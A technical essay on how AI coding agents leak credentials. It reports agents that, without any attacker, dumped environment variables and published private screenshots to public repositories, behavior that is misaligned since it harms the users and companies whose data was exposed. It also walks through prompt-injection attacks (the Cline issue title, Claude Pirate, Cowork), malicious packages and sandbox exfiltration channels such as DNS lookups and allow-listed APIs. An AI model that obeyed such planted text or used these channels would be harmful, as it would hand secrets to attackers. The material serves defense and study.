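If a published test used a fixed set of known attacks, a low attack success rate may mean only that the model has learned to recognize those attacks. This includes tests in system cards, the documents that developers release with new models. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks approached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A more informative test would let attackers revise their text after each failure, and would report how often they succeeded within a given number of attempts.

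The number of attempts matters because an attacker can try again with almost no effort. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. Reducing the rate to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but with 1,000 attempts it is about 63% again.

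Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that 1% of possible wordings always work against an agent and the rest never do. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen wording 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance. Real agents seem to be partly like this, since some of the 212 framings worked far more often than others.

Attackers can also learn from their failures, so 63% is too low. The researcher who attacked OpenHands reworded the request after each refusal, and RyotaK refined his text until Claude ran the commands. If many projects use the same harness and model, a wording that works on one may also work on most of the others. But maintainers may notice a series of strange bug reports and block the account before an attempt succeeds.

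Once an attack gets through, a more capable agent is better at completing it, as when Devin corrected its own failed requests. Lan and colleagues suggest that larger models may also be more vulnerable to attack because they follow instructions more reliably. However, they tested only one small model, and the low success rates of ordinary injections on larger models are evidence against this as a general rule.

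Better models therefore reduce the risk in each run, perhaps by a lot, but they don't set a limit on what a persistent attacker can get. File permissions and process boundaries can have flaws too, but when they are correctly enforced, repeating an attempt doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

### Leaks with no attacker

An agent can also expose credentials while trying to help. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, TechRadar, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords. According to the report, the assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, exposing production passwords and tokens for a human resources system.

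The report relies at least partly on the agent's own admission, which is weaker evidence than a log of its actions. But the behavior is plausible, because listing the environment variables is a normal way to investigate a missing setting, and the list contains passwords alongside harmless settings.

A larger and better documented case involved screenshots rather than keys. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, September 2026) describes a leak that affected more than 300 organizations and included billing records. According to *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026), developers had asked their agents to show how things looked before and after a change. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach images to a proposed code change, so the agents created public repositories, uploaded the screenshots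 there and linked to them. Glow, the security company that found the images, reproduced the behavior in a lab.

These agents leaked private data without anyone misleading them. They had a legitimate task, access to the data and a way to publish it, and they chose a public location so that reviewers could see the images. Training a model to reject planted instructions wouldn't prevent this kind of leak, because it happens without them.

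### Confirmed thefts

Criminals have stolen keys through AI agents, but the two best documented cases don't prove that planted text alone was enough.

In March 2026, an attacker stole a model API key from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that failed to check who was visiting. The attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over the next three weeks, he used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also uses a lot of computing, and the key had no spending limit.

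METR doesn't specify whether the key was in an environment variable. The attacker also gave the agent instructions directly, as its user would, so the theft wasn't an indirect prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text in a document for a command. It does confirm that an agent with access to a key may hand it over.

The case of Cline, an open-source coding agent, is closer to the running example. In December 2025, its maintainers set up a triage agent that any GitHub user could trigger by opening an issue. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan describes reporting the danger on January 1, 2026, and publishing it on February 9 after getting no response. Cline removed the triage workflow that day and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for publishing packages to npm and left the exposed one active. On February 17, someone used the exposed token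 to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Cline withdrew that version about eight hours later.

Cline confirmed that someone stole and misused the token, but how the thief got it is less certain. The Hacker News reports that the thief used a prompt injection in an issue title, but adnanthekhan writes only that this was the most obvious path. He found signs that someone had tampered with the project's build cache between January 31 and February 3, before he published.

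The only secret directly exposed in the triage agent's environment was the Anthropic API key. But the triage job shared a cache with the job that published nightly releases, which had the publishing tokens, including the one for npm. Hostile code in the triage job could plant files in that cache for the release job to load.

To test the first step, adnanthekhan made a copy of Cline's repository and opened an issue whose title looked like a tool error and told the agent to install a package. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in every attempt. The package's install script could read and send a key as soon as it ran, so the issue title didn't have to get the model to do either.

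## How an installed package reads the same key without misleading the model

In adnanthekhan's test of Cline's triage agent, the issue title only had to get the model to install a package. Packages also reach agents without prompt injection, because the project already depends on them or the agent chose them for a task. Once a package's code runs, it can read the environment variables of its process, regardless of how the model judged the package.

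### When a package's code runs

A package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, can include scripts that the package manager runs during installation. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling code for the user's machine, but they inherit whatever environment variables the package manager passes down. Many Python packages come ready-built, and installing one only unpacks its files. Others come as source code, and building them can also run the author's code.

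Code can also run on import, when a program loads the package, and it then runs inside that program's process. Other code runs only when the program calls one of the package's functions or someone runs a command the package provides. In Python, a package can also place a start-up file among the installed libraries. Code in that file runs whenever that copy of Python starts, even for programs that never use the package.

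A malicious package can try to read the triage agent's secrets more than once. Its install script runs when the agent sets up the project, and its import code runs when the agent starts the tests. If the maintainers withhold a database password during installation but supply it to the tests, the import code can still read it.

A malicious package can read the key and send it out itself, so it needs at most the model's decision to install it, whereas a prompt injection needs the model to do both. adnanthekhan notes that the install script runs as part of the install command, so the model can't inspect it first unless it downloads and reads the package separately. If the package is already on the project's list of dependencies, installing it is part of the model's task. Reducing the success rate of prompt injections from 1% to 0.1% doesn't stop such a package, because its script runs on every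 install.

### What agents add to an old problem

Malicious packages were a serious problem before agents installed them. In September and November 2025, self-spreading malware called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of npm packages. It stole developers' credentials and used any npm tokens it found to publish infected versions of the developers' packages.

A malicious package steals the same keys whether a developer or an agent installs it. But agents install packages more freely, often with nobody watching, and nearly always in an environment that contains a model API key. They also choose packages themselves, largely by reading descriptions that the packages' authors wrote.

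*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign aimed at that choice. Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, named the malware PromptMink and links it to a North Korean group. The attackers published bait packages with useful cryptocurrency functions and no malicious code. Each bait package depended on many other packages. Most of these were popular and genuine, but a few stole data. When npm removed one of the data-stealing packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and pointed the bait to it. The bait packages stayed up and kept their reputation.

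On February 28, 2026, a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) added one of the bait packages to openpaw-graveyard, an open-source agent that trades cryptocurrency. The commit listed Claude Opus as a co-author, which shows that Claude helped with the change but not whether Claude or the developer picked the package. Either of them could have read the bait package's entire code without finding anything wrong, because the code that carried out the theft was in another package that it depended on.

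The early versions searched the working directory for .env and JSON files and sent them to the attackers. Later versions searched users' home directories, copied the source code of whole projects and added the attackers' SSH key to the machine so they could log in.

Pezo thinks the real targets may have been coding agents rather than people. He points to the large number of packages, the boastful documentation for each, and two known cases of use, both involving agents. In one of them, a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, explained that it needed a function from a bait package to create a cryptocurrency.

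Two cases are limited evidence, and ReversingLabs sells package-scanning tools for coding agents. But Pezo is right that attackers gain an advantage when a model chooses the package. They can test a description on the same model their victims use and rewrite it until the model recommends the package, which they can't do with the developer they hope to fool.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. Programs that use it often hold several model API keys, which LiteLLM needs to call the models. Environment scrubbing doesn't protect the keys if a package like this turns malicious, because scrubbing removes secrets only from child processes, and LiteLLM can run inside the process that makes the model calls.

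On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner in the project's build pipeline that attackers had already compromised. The maintainers believe this exposed the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI and left the project's public source code unchanged, so anyone reviewing that code would have seen nothing wrong.

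According to Datadog Security Labs, the same campaign had already moved through npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub (Aqua is the maker of Trivy), and Checkmarx, another security company. Three days after LiteLLM, it reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which malware steals tokens from developers' machines, the attackers use any publishing tokens to alter more packages, and those packages steal more tokens.

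The malicious code in LiteLLM version 1.82.7 was in the proxy server module, so it ran when a program loaded that module. The other malicious version, 1.82.8, also added a Python start-up file, so its code ran whenever Python started.

A bug in the start-up file led to its discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the code started another Python process, which triggered the same file and started another, until the machine crashed. An engineer at FutureSearch, which makes AI research tools, investigated his frozen laptop with Claude Code's help and found the malware.

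The malware had reached the laptop through Cursor, an AI coding tool. When Cursor started an MCP server, a package runner fetched the server's dependencies, including the newest version of LiteLLM, so no model had to choose LiteLLM or obey any planted text. According to FutureSearch's timeline, the download happened six minutes after the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8.

The code copied environment variables, SSH keys, .env files, cloud credentials, database passwords, shell history and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's. If it found a Kubernetes token, it also tried to read every secret in the cluster (a group of machines that runs containers) and to install a backdoor on each machine. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advises anyone who installed and ran these versions to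 assume the attackers had every credential available to LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received the first malware report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. By then, a 40-minute window would have ended.

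The download counts differ for the same reason. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a FutureSearch analysis that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over its longer period. The rates are about 1,020 and 780 downloads per minute, so the counts are broadly compatible. Neither count measures how many keys the attackers obtained, since automated builds can download a package many times and a downloaded package doesn't always run.

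### Bitwarden's command-line tool, April 2026

Bitwarden is a password manager with a command-line tool that lets scripts fetch stored passwords. On April 22, 2026, attackers published an altered version of the tool on npm. Socket's *Bitwarden CLI Compromised in Ongoing Checkmarx Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports that they appear to have got in through a compromised GitHub Action in Bitwarden's build pipeline. Attackers also reached LiteLLM through a tool that its maintainers used to build it.

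SOCRadar found that the altered package's install script and its "bw" command, which users type to run the tool, both started the attackers' loader. Someone who had turned off install scripts would therefore still have run the malware when they first used the tool.

The malware searched environment variables, SSH keys, npm settings, cloud credentials, and configuration files for Claude and MCP servers. These configuration files are worth stealing because they often contain the API keys for an agent's tools.

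On GitHub's runners, the malware also searched for GitHub tokens in the memory of the runner program, which handles the secrets for the whole job. Yama's default setting should stop an ordinary process from reading that memory this way, but GitHub's own Linux runners let jobs become root without a password, so a malicious package there can look for secrets that nobody put into its environment.

To get the data out, the malware could create public repositories under the victim's GitHub account and store the encrypted results there. A runner that needs GitHub for its normal work can't simply block that traffic. The malware also used stolen npm tokens to add malicious install scripts to other packages the victim could publish, as Shai-Hulud had done. It labeled the repositories "Shai-Hulud: The Third Coming", though Socket couldn't determine whether the same people were behind both.

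Bitwarden (2026) states that the package was available for 93 minutes, from 5:57 to 7:30 p.m. Eastern time, and that its investigation found no evidence of anyone accessing users' stored passwords. A member of Bitwarden's forum put the number of downloads at 334. That is plausible, since the tool normally gets more than 70,000 downloads a week according to Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools*, which averages about 650 every 93 minutes.

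### Packages that take files instead

Some malicious packages ignore environment variables. One of them, codexui-android, took a credential file, where coding agents often save a login token so that the user doesn't have to sign in each time. Removing secrets from the environment would not have stopped codexui-android or the early versions of PromptMink. Moving a key from a variable to an ordinary file protects it from malware that looks only at variables, but the LiteLLM and Bitwarden malware searched both variables and files.

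### Agent skills

A skill is an installable bundle of instructions and scripts that an agent uses to perform a task, such as collecting data from a website. The harness puts the instructions into the model's context, and the model runs the scripts when a task requires them. In many agents, the scripts run on the user's machine with the same access as the agent. A skill can therefore expose the key by both routes, since its instructions can mislead the model and its scripts can read the environment directly.

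Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often skills expose credentials. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the SkillsMP marketplace in February 2026. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates.

The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in a container that held fake credentials, some of them in environment variables. Every fake credential had a unique marker, so they could tell which skill had exposed it. Each skill did its ordinary task three times, then three more times with instructions to reveal credentials hidden in the content it processed. Of the candidates, 1,427 behaved suspiciously. Three reviewers compared each skill's behavior with its documentation and cleared 907, since a skill that uses a service has to send that service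 its key.

The remaining 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, exposed credentials improperly. The reviewers classed 437 of these (84%) as accidental and 83 (16%) as malicious, or about one malicious skill in every 205 sampled.

Printed output caused 352 of the 437 accidental cases. Developers often print a token while testing their code and forget to remove that line. In an ordinary program, the token appears on the developer's own screen, but in an agent it also enters the model's context, where an attacker can use planted text to make the model reveal it.

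In 237 of the accidental cases, the skill leaked at most once in its three ordinary runs but leaked when it processed planted instructions. A scan for malicious code might pass such a skill, because the leak needs an attacker's text to trigger it. Chen and colleagues' headline claim that 466 skills leak during normal execution also looks too strong, since by their own counts only 283 leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs.

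Of the 83 malicious skills, the researchers found 55 with backdoors or similar code that let an attacker run commands on the machine, and 16 that stole credentials directly. An attacker with a backdoor can read the environment variables later.

The 3.1% is a share of the skills published on one marketplace, so it doesn't measure how often people install leaky ones. A few popular skills could account for most use and be safer or more dangerous than average. The true share of leaky skills may also be higher, because the researchers set aside 8,343 skills that contained none of their keywords, and malicious authors often disguise their code.

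### From package to planted text

A malicious package can also use prompt injection to reach secrets its own code can't. SANDWORM_MODE, a group of malicious npm packages from early 2026, planted instructions for the coding assistants on the machines it infected. If an install script runs in a sandbox without access to the user's credential files, but the script can change a file that the assistant later reads as guidance, the assistant may open the credential files with its own, wider access. The planted instructions can remain after the user deletes the package.

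A developer who finds a malicious package therefore also has to check the assistant's settings and instruction files. The model's resistance to injection matters here only for secrets the package couldn't take by itself.

### From planted text to package

The Cline compromise very probably ran in the opposite direction, starting with planted text and ending with a stolen publishing token. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the title of a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. Someone had opened the issue in Cline's repository on January 28, 2026, from an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation. In the title, the person mentioned a performance problem and told Claude to install a package before continuing. The package's install script then downloaded and ran another script. Five minutes after opening the issue, the person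 closed it and changed the title to "user error".

The text closely matched adnanthekhan's tests. He had reported the method to Cline privately, but others could see it because he had run the tests in a copy of Cline's repository that was public at the time. Bargury concludes with high confidence that the person found the attack in that copy, used it to steal Cline's publishing credentials and later released the unauthorized version.

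Bargury couldn't recover the script that the package downloaded, and he has no record of the token leaving Cline's release job. But the rest of the timeline fits, since the suspicious failures in that job began three days after the issue. On February 10, someone anonymously wrote to adnanthekhan, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline on npm and on OpenVSX, a registry of code-editor extensions. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says an attacker could have taken the same path from issue title to shared cache to publishing token, but doesn't confirm that this attacker did.

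After deleting the wrong token, Cline checked npm's page for managing the organization's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads before Cline withdrew the release. The release's only change was to add OpenClaw, genuine open-source software, so Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point. The same token would have let the attacker publish malware like LiteLLM's to the same users. A single planted issue title can therefore lead to thefts on thousands of machines whose agents never read it.

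### What package defenses miss

Developers can make a malicious package less likely to reach the agent with three common measures: pinning versions (installing only exact versions chosen earlier), disabling install scripts, and waiting a few days before accepting a new release. The table shows how each measure would have worked for someone exposed to the four packages.

| Package | Pinning an earlier version | Disabling install scripts | Waiting three days |
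|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Effective | No effect, because the code ran on import or when Python started | Effective |
| Bitwarden's command-line tool | Effective | Effective only until the user ran the tool | Effective |
| Cline's unauthorized release | Effective | Effective | Effective |
| PromptMink | No effect, because the project was adding the package for the first time | No effect, because the code ran when a program used the package | No effect, because malicious versions had been available for months |

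Pinning worked during the LiteLLM attack. The project's official Docker image used pinned versions, and the maintainers report that its users were unaffected. But PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version, and the analysis Willison cites found that 88% of 2,337 packages depending on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions.

A proper lock file records each package's version number and checksum, so the package manager can reject an altered file. PyPI warns that the widely used "pip freeze" command records only names and versions. A lock file also protects only the project that uses it. As FutureSearch points out, if a developer publishes a library that accepts any recent LiteLLM, people who install the library get the newest compatible version, whatever the developer's own lock file contains. A lock file also didn't cover the MCP server that Cursor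 started, because the package runner fetched its dependencies fresh.

Tools in the build pipeline need pinning too, since the attackers reached LiteLLM and Bitwarden through them. PyPI recommends identifying GitHub Actions by commit hash rather than version tag, because anyone who controls an Action's repository can move a tag to different code.

Disabling install scripts helps most on a machine that downloads packages but never runs them. It protects the triage agent less, because the agent has to run the project's tests, which import the packages. Some packages also need their install scripts to work, and developers who make exceptions for them have to decide which authors to trust.

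A delay gives other people time to find the malware. PyPI suggests three days, which is longer than the few hours that the malicious LiteLLM, Bitwarden and Cline releases were available. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends pairing it with a scanner that identifies those fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools for updating dependencies, skip the delay for security updates by default.

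Waiting three days to install new packages should still help if everyone does it, though mostly against malware that scanners can recognize, because researchers scan new packages without installing them for real work. In the telnyx attack, reports from people PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload. But malware that people notice only after installing it might be found three days later if everyone waited. FutureSearch, for example, discovered the LiteLLM malware because a laptop had installed it within minutes. Even a week's delay could have been too short for the first PromptMink package, which ReversingLabs had detected by September 25, 2025, but npm didn't remove until October 7.

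An agent with a shell can also undo all three measures by changing a lock file, turning install scripts back on or overriding the delay for a single command. An attacker can instruct it to do so through planted text. The package in the Cline attack came from a GitHub commit rather than npm's registry, so a delay based on the registry's publication dates would have had no date to check. Maintainers can enforce the rules more reliably outside the agent, for example by running their own package server that offers only approved versions and blocking the runner from downloading packages from anywhere else. Blocking every other source is difficult for the triage agent because GitHub also hosts packages, and the agent needs GitHub to read bug reports and post comments.

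## Why a sandbox does not contain a key placed inside it

The triage agent's need for GitHub also limits how well a sandbox can protect its secrets. Suppose the maintainers put the whole agent in a sandbox, including its harness, its shell, the project's packages and both secrets. A malicious package can then do much less harm to the rest of the machine, but it may still be able to read the secrets and can probably send them out.

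### What a sandbox protects

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes sandboxing as letting a program see and use only explicitly allowed resources, which protects everything else. For example, a developer's laptop may hold many of the things the LiteLLM malware searched for, such as SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, but a sandbox without the developer's home directory holds none of these unless someone puts them there.

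Sandboxes also keep customers apart on shared computers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a service for agents, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, that gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate memory and files. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, code in one microVM can't reach another customer's work, and AWS destroys the microVM when the session ends.

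A firm boundary also reduces how closely people have to watch an agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. After Anthropic added a sandbox for shell commands, with network access off by default, requests fell by 84%.

These protections don't depend on the model's judgement, and they work against malicious packages as well as planted text. But they protect only what is outside the sandbox, and a key in the agent's environment variables is inside it, along with the code that might steal it.

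### How a key leaves a working sandbox

Reading the key doesn't break any of the sandbox's rules. The sandbox lets the agent's processes run, and a process can read its own environment variables, as the harness did in Microsoft's file-reading attack. AWS warns that any code in an AgentCore microVM can get the cloud credentials that the service supplies there. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) says that an agent that follows planted instructions can use everything mounted into its container unless something also checks each action.

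The agent also needs to send information out to do its job. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for agents, lists model APIs, package registries and documentation servers among the places agents legitimately contact. The triage agent has to post its findings on GitHub as well.

Anything that carries text the agent chooses can carry a key, because a key is only about a hundred characters long and fits easily in a comment on a bug report. If each character is one of 64 possibilities, the key contains at most about 600 bits of information, so even a very slow channel can carry it eventually. A limit on large uploads that might protect a customer database would not stop a key from getting out.

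*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) writes the requirements for exfiltration, meaning moving data to where an attacker can read it, as a conjunction:

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

An attack that steals a secret needs five things: access to the secret, a trigger that starts the attack, the authority to propose or carry out an action, an allowed way out, and an adversary who can receive and decode the result. A defender can stop the attack by removing any one of them. If the key is readable inside the sandbox, the attack has access to the secret from the start. A strict sandbox can still block the way out, and no adversary receives the result if only trusted people ever see what comes out. But the key's safety then depends on controlling everything that leaves the sandbox.

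The key has to be protected in advance because its theft may be hard to spot afterward. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a script that reads its own environment variables is harder to detect than one that reads a credentials file, because it doesn't have to open a file. The script can then send the key over the same connections the agent uses for its work. Anthropic found that after a successful attack of this kind, the log shows only an authorized request to a service.

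### The confinement problem

Computer scientists knew about this weakness long before AI agents existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Operating systems could already stop the program from reading anything except the data the customer gave it, but they couldn't stop it from passing that data to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong result, usually leaves the customer no evidence that anything went wrong.

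Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak data into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other stored data that the service can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels are ones the service needs for its work, such as the bill it sends, since the service's owner gets a copy. Covert channels are ones nobody meant for communication. For example, a service can encode a message by varying how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can read the message from the slowdowns.

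The triage agent has all three channels. It can write to a build cache that other jobs load, as Cline's agent could, and it could encode a message in the timing of its requests. But an attacker hardly needs either of these, because the agent's legitimate channel is a public comment that can contain any text.

Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the confined program never calls any other program, including the operating system. He called this "quite impractical". He also proposed masking, where the customer determines everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. This works for a bill, because the service's owner can publish the prices and the customer can calculate the total. It doesn't work for the triage agent's comment, because the maintainers need the agent to work out what the comment should say.

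If the customer can accept some leakage, Lampson's easier alternative was to limit how much information a channel can carry. Suppose an agent can run any command but can publish only one of 16 labels for each bug report. Each label can carry four bits, so leaking 600 bits would take 150 reports. This limit would protect the repository token, which changes with every job. But the model API key stays the same across reports, so a patient attacker could collect it piece by piece.

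According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow it down unreasonably. The legitimate channel is harder to close for agents than for the systems Lipner considered, because an agent's comment is useful only if the agent can write freely.

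The maintainers do have one advantage over Lampson's customer, who had to hand over her data because the service's job was to process it. The project's tests don't need the model API key, so the maintainers can keep it outside the sandbox and have a credential broker use it on the agent's behalf.

### Uploads to the attacker's own account

In 2025, Anthropic began letting code in Claude's hosted sandbox use the network. By default, the code could reach only a short list of domains, mostly for downloading packages. Johann Rehberger's *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red that October, points out that the first domain on the list was Anthropic's own API. All of Anthropic's customers use that same API, and an attacker can be one of them.

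Rehberger planted instructions in a document and asked Claude to summarize it. Claude saved the user's most recent chat to a file, then uploaded the file to Rehberger's account using an API key included in the planted text. The service accepted files of up to 30 MB, about 300,000 times the size of a key.

He reported the problem on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, calling it a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. On October 30, Anthropic said that this had been a mistake and that such reports were in scope.

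Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for general office work, as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same route worked in Cowork. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential real estate files and uploaded a document with hidden instructions. Cowork then sent a loan estimate, including partial social security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. That test used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 sent customer records out the same way.

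In its account of the Cowork case, Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The list of permitted domains, or allow-list, included Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it. The proxy that enforced the list checked where each request was going and correctly let requests to the API through. Anthropic now thinks of an allow-list entry as granting access to every function the domain offers, which here included uploading files to anyone's account.

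Anthropic fixed the problem with a different proxy, which intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

The two demonstrated attacks took a chat and users' files, but no keys. Anthropic kept Cowork users' credentials in the host computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine, so the attack on Cowork couldn't have taken them. It could take the files because Cowork needed them inside the virtual machine to work on them.

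### Name lookups from Amazon's sandbox

AgentCore includes a Code Interpreter, which runs code an agent writes. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode allows full internet access, and VPC mode connects the interpreter to a private network the customer controls. AWS described sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reported that code in sandbox mode could still look up the names of outside websites. A computer does this to find a site's numeric address before connecting to it. If the nearest server doesn't have the address, the request can go on to a server run by whoever owns the name. The owner can then receive a message from the sandbox in the request and send one back in the answer, even if the sandbox never connects to the site.

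AWS left lookups on because customers wanted the interpreter to read and write files in S3, Amazon's storage service, which requires looking up S3's address. But AWS didn't restrict lookups to S3.

BeyondTrust's researchers used planted instructions in a data file to get their code into the interpreter, then controlled it entirely through lookups. BeyondTrust gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
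|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the problem |
| September 4 | AWS reproduces it |
| October 20 | BeyondTrust demonstrates full interactive control |
| November 1 | AWS deploys a fix |
| November 17 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix and is working on a better one |
| December 23 | AWS decides not to fix the problem and to change its documentation instead |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
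| April 15, 2026 | AWS blocks the route |

The fix came 226 days after the report but only 30 days after publication. In between, AWS said its services were operating as expected.

The data in BeyondTrust's demonstration came from S3, not from environment variables. The researchers had put made-up customer records, financial figures and API keys in a storage area in their own account, and the interpreter had permission to read it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, independently found the same opening and reported it in November 2025. The team sent out only a test string, but noted that environment variables, source code and cloud credentials could be sent out the same way.

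### Credentials the platform supplies

AgentCore's sandbox could still have contained secrets even if every secret had been removed from the environment variables. A customer can assign the interpreter a role, which is a set of permissions in the customer's AWS account. Code inside the microVM can then get temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service, an internal address that supplies information about the machine.

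Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes how the company's Nigel Sood retrieved these credentials in sandbox mode. He had permission to run code in the interpreter, so a command could return the credentials as output and he didn't need DNS lookups to get them out. The sandbox blocked connections to most AWS services, which made many of the role's permissions useless inside it, but the same credentials worked outside. AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behavior and that customers were responsible for limiting what their roles could do.

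Some of those roles had broad permissions. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AgentCore's starter kit could read every S3 storage bucket in the account and had full access to Secrets Manager, where AWS customers keep their other keys. Unit 42 observed that people often give an interpreter in sandbox mode permissions they would never give one with internet access, because they trust the word "sandbox". It gives no figures, but if it is right, overstating a sandbox's isolation can put more valuable credentials at risk.

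Since February 14, 2026, new agents on AgentCore have used a version of the metadata service that requires a session token. This helps against an attacker who can only trick an application into fetching a web address. It doesn't help against code running in the microVM, which can request the token itself. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* confirms that such code can still read the credentials. The same post recommends creating a Code Interpreter without a role if it doesn't need to call AWS, so there are no role credentials to steal.

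### Cutting off the network

Blocking all egress, meaning all traffic that leaves the sandbox, would have stopped the uploads from Claude's sandbox and Cowork, and the lookups from AgentCore. It also suits many tasks. For example, a test suite can often run without a network once its packages are installed.

The effect of blocking all network access depends on whether the harness runs inside the sandbox. If it does, it can't call the model, so the agent can't run. If only the harness's commands run in the sandbox, they can't download packages, look up documentation or test code that talks to an online service. A complete block is also hard to maintain. In earlier versions of AgentCore's sandbox mode, customers wanted to use S3, which needed name lookups, and those lookups provided a way to send data out of the sandbox.

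Sandlock suggests splitting a task into stages so that no stage both reads untrusted text and has network access. For the triage agent, one sandbox could download packages without holding any secrets, and another could run the tests offline. Posting the comment is harder to separate, because the stage that posts it needs output from the stage that reads the bug report, and an attacker may have influenced that output. The maintainers could restrict the output to a few fixed fields, such as whether the bug is real and which version it affects, but they'd lose the explanation that makes the comment useful.

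Even in an offline sandbox, a command returns its output to the harness, which is how Sood got his credentials. If the command can read a key, its output can contain that key, and the triage agent may copy it into a public comment.

This is less of a problem if no outsider sees the output. Suppose a developer runs an agent's commands offline on her laptop and reads the results herself. A malicious package can read the key and print it, but the attacker doesn't receive it. The key is fairly safe as long as the package can't leave a copy in a file that she later publishes, or change the project's code to steal the key when she runs it outside the sandbox. She also has to keep the output away from any harness that would include it in requests to other services.

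### Allowing only trusted hosts

Most agents need some network access, so their operators use an allow-list of destinations. The experiment by Lan and colleagues showed that this is much better than an open network. But the attacks on Claude's sandbox and Cowork worked because the attacker could receive data at a destination on the list.

AgentCore has a similar problem that remained after AWS blocked outside lookups. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* showed that code in sandbox mode could read and write S3 buckets belonging to other AWS customers. An attacker could therefore create a bucket in their own account and use it to send commands to the interpreter and receive the results. If the bucket was publicly accessible, the interpreter didn't need an IAM role. Sonrai Security doesn't call this a vulnerability, since S3 access is documented and AWS can't know which buckets each customer needs.

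Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, retested the service on April 26. In sandbox mode, lookups of outside names now failed, and of the four AWS services he tried, only S3 accepted a connection. He considers this mode acceptable for many tasks with untrusted input, and suggests that an attack through S3 would need a role with permission to write to the attacker's storage. But he didn't test such an attack, and Sonrai Security got one to work without that permission, so Sonrai's less favorable assessment is better supported. AWS is also cautious in one of its compliance rules, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which fails an interpreter in sandbox mode as well as in public mode.

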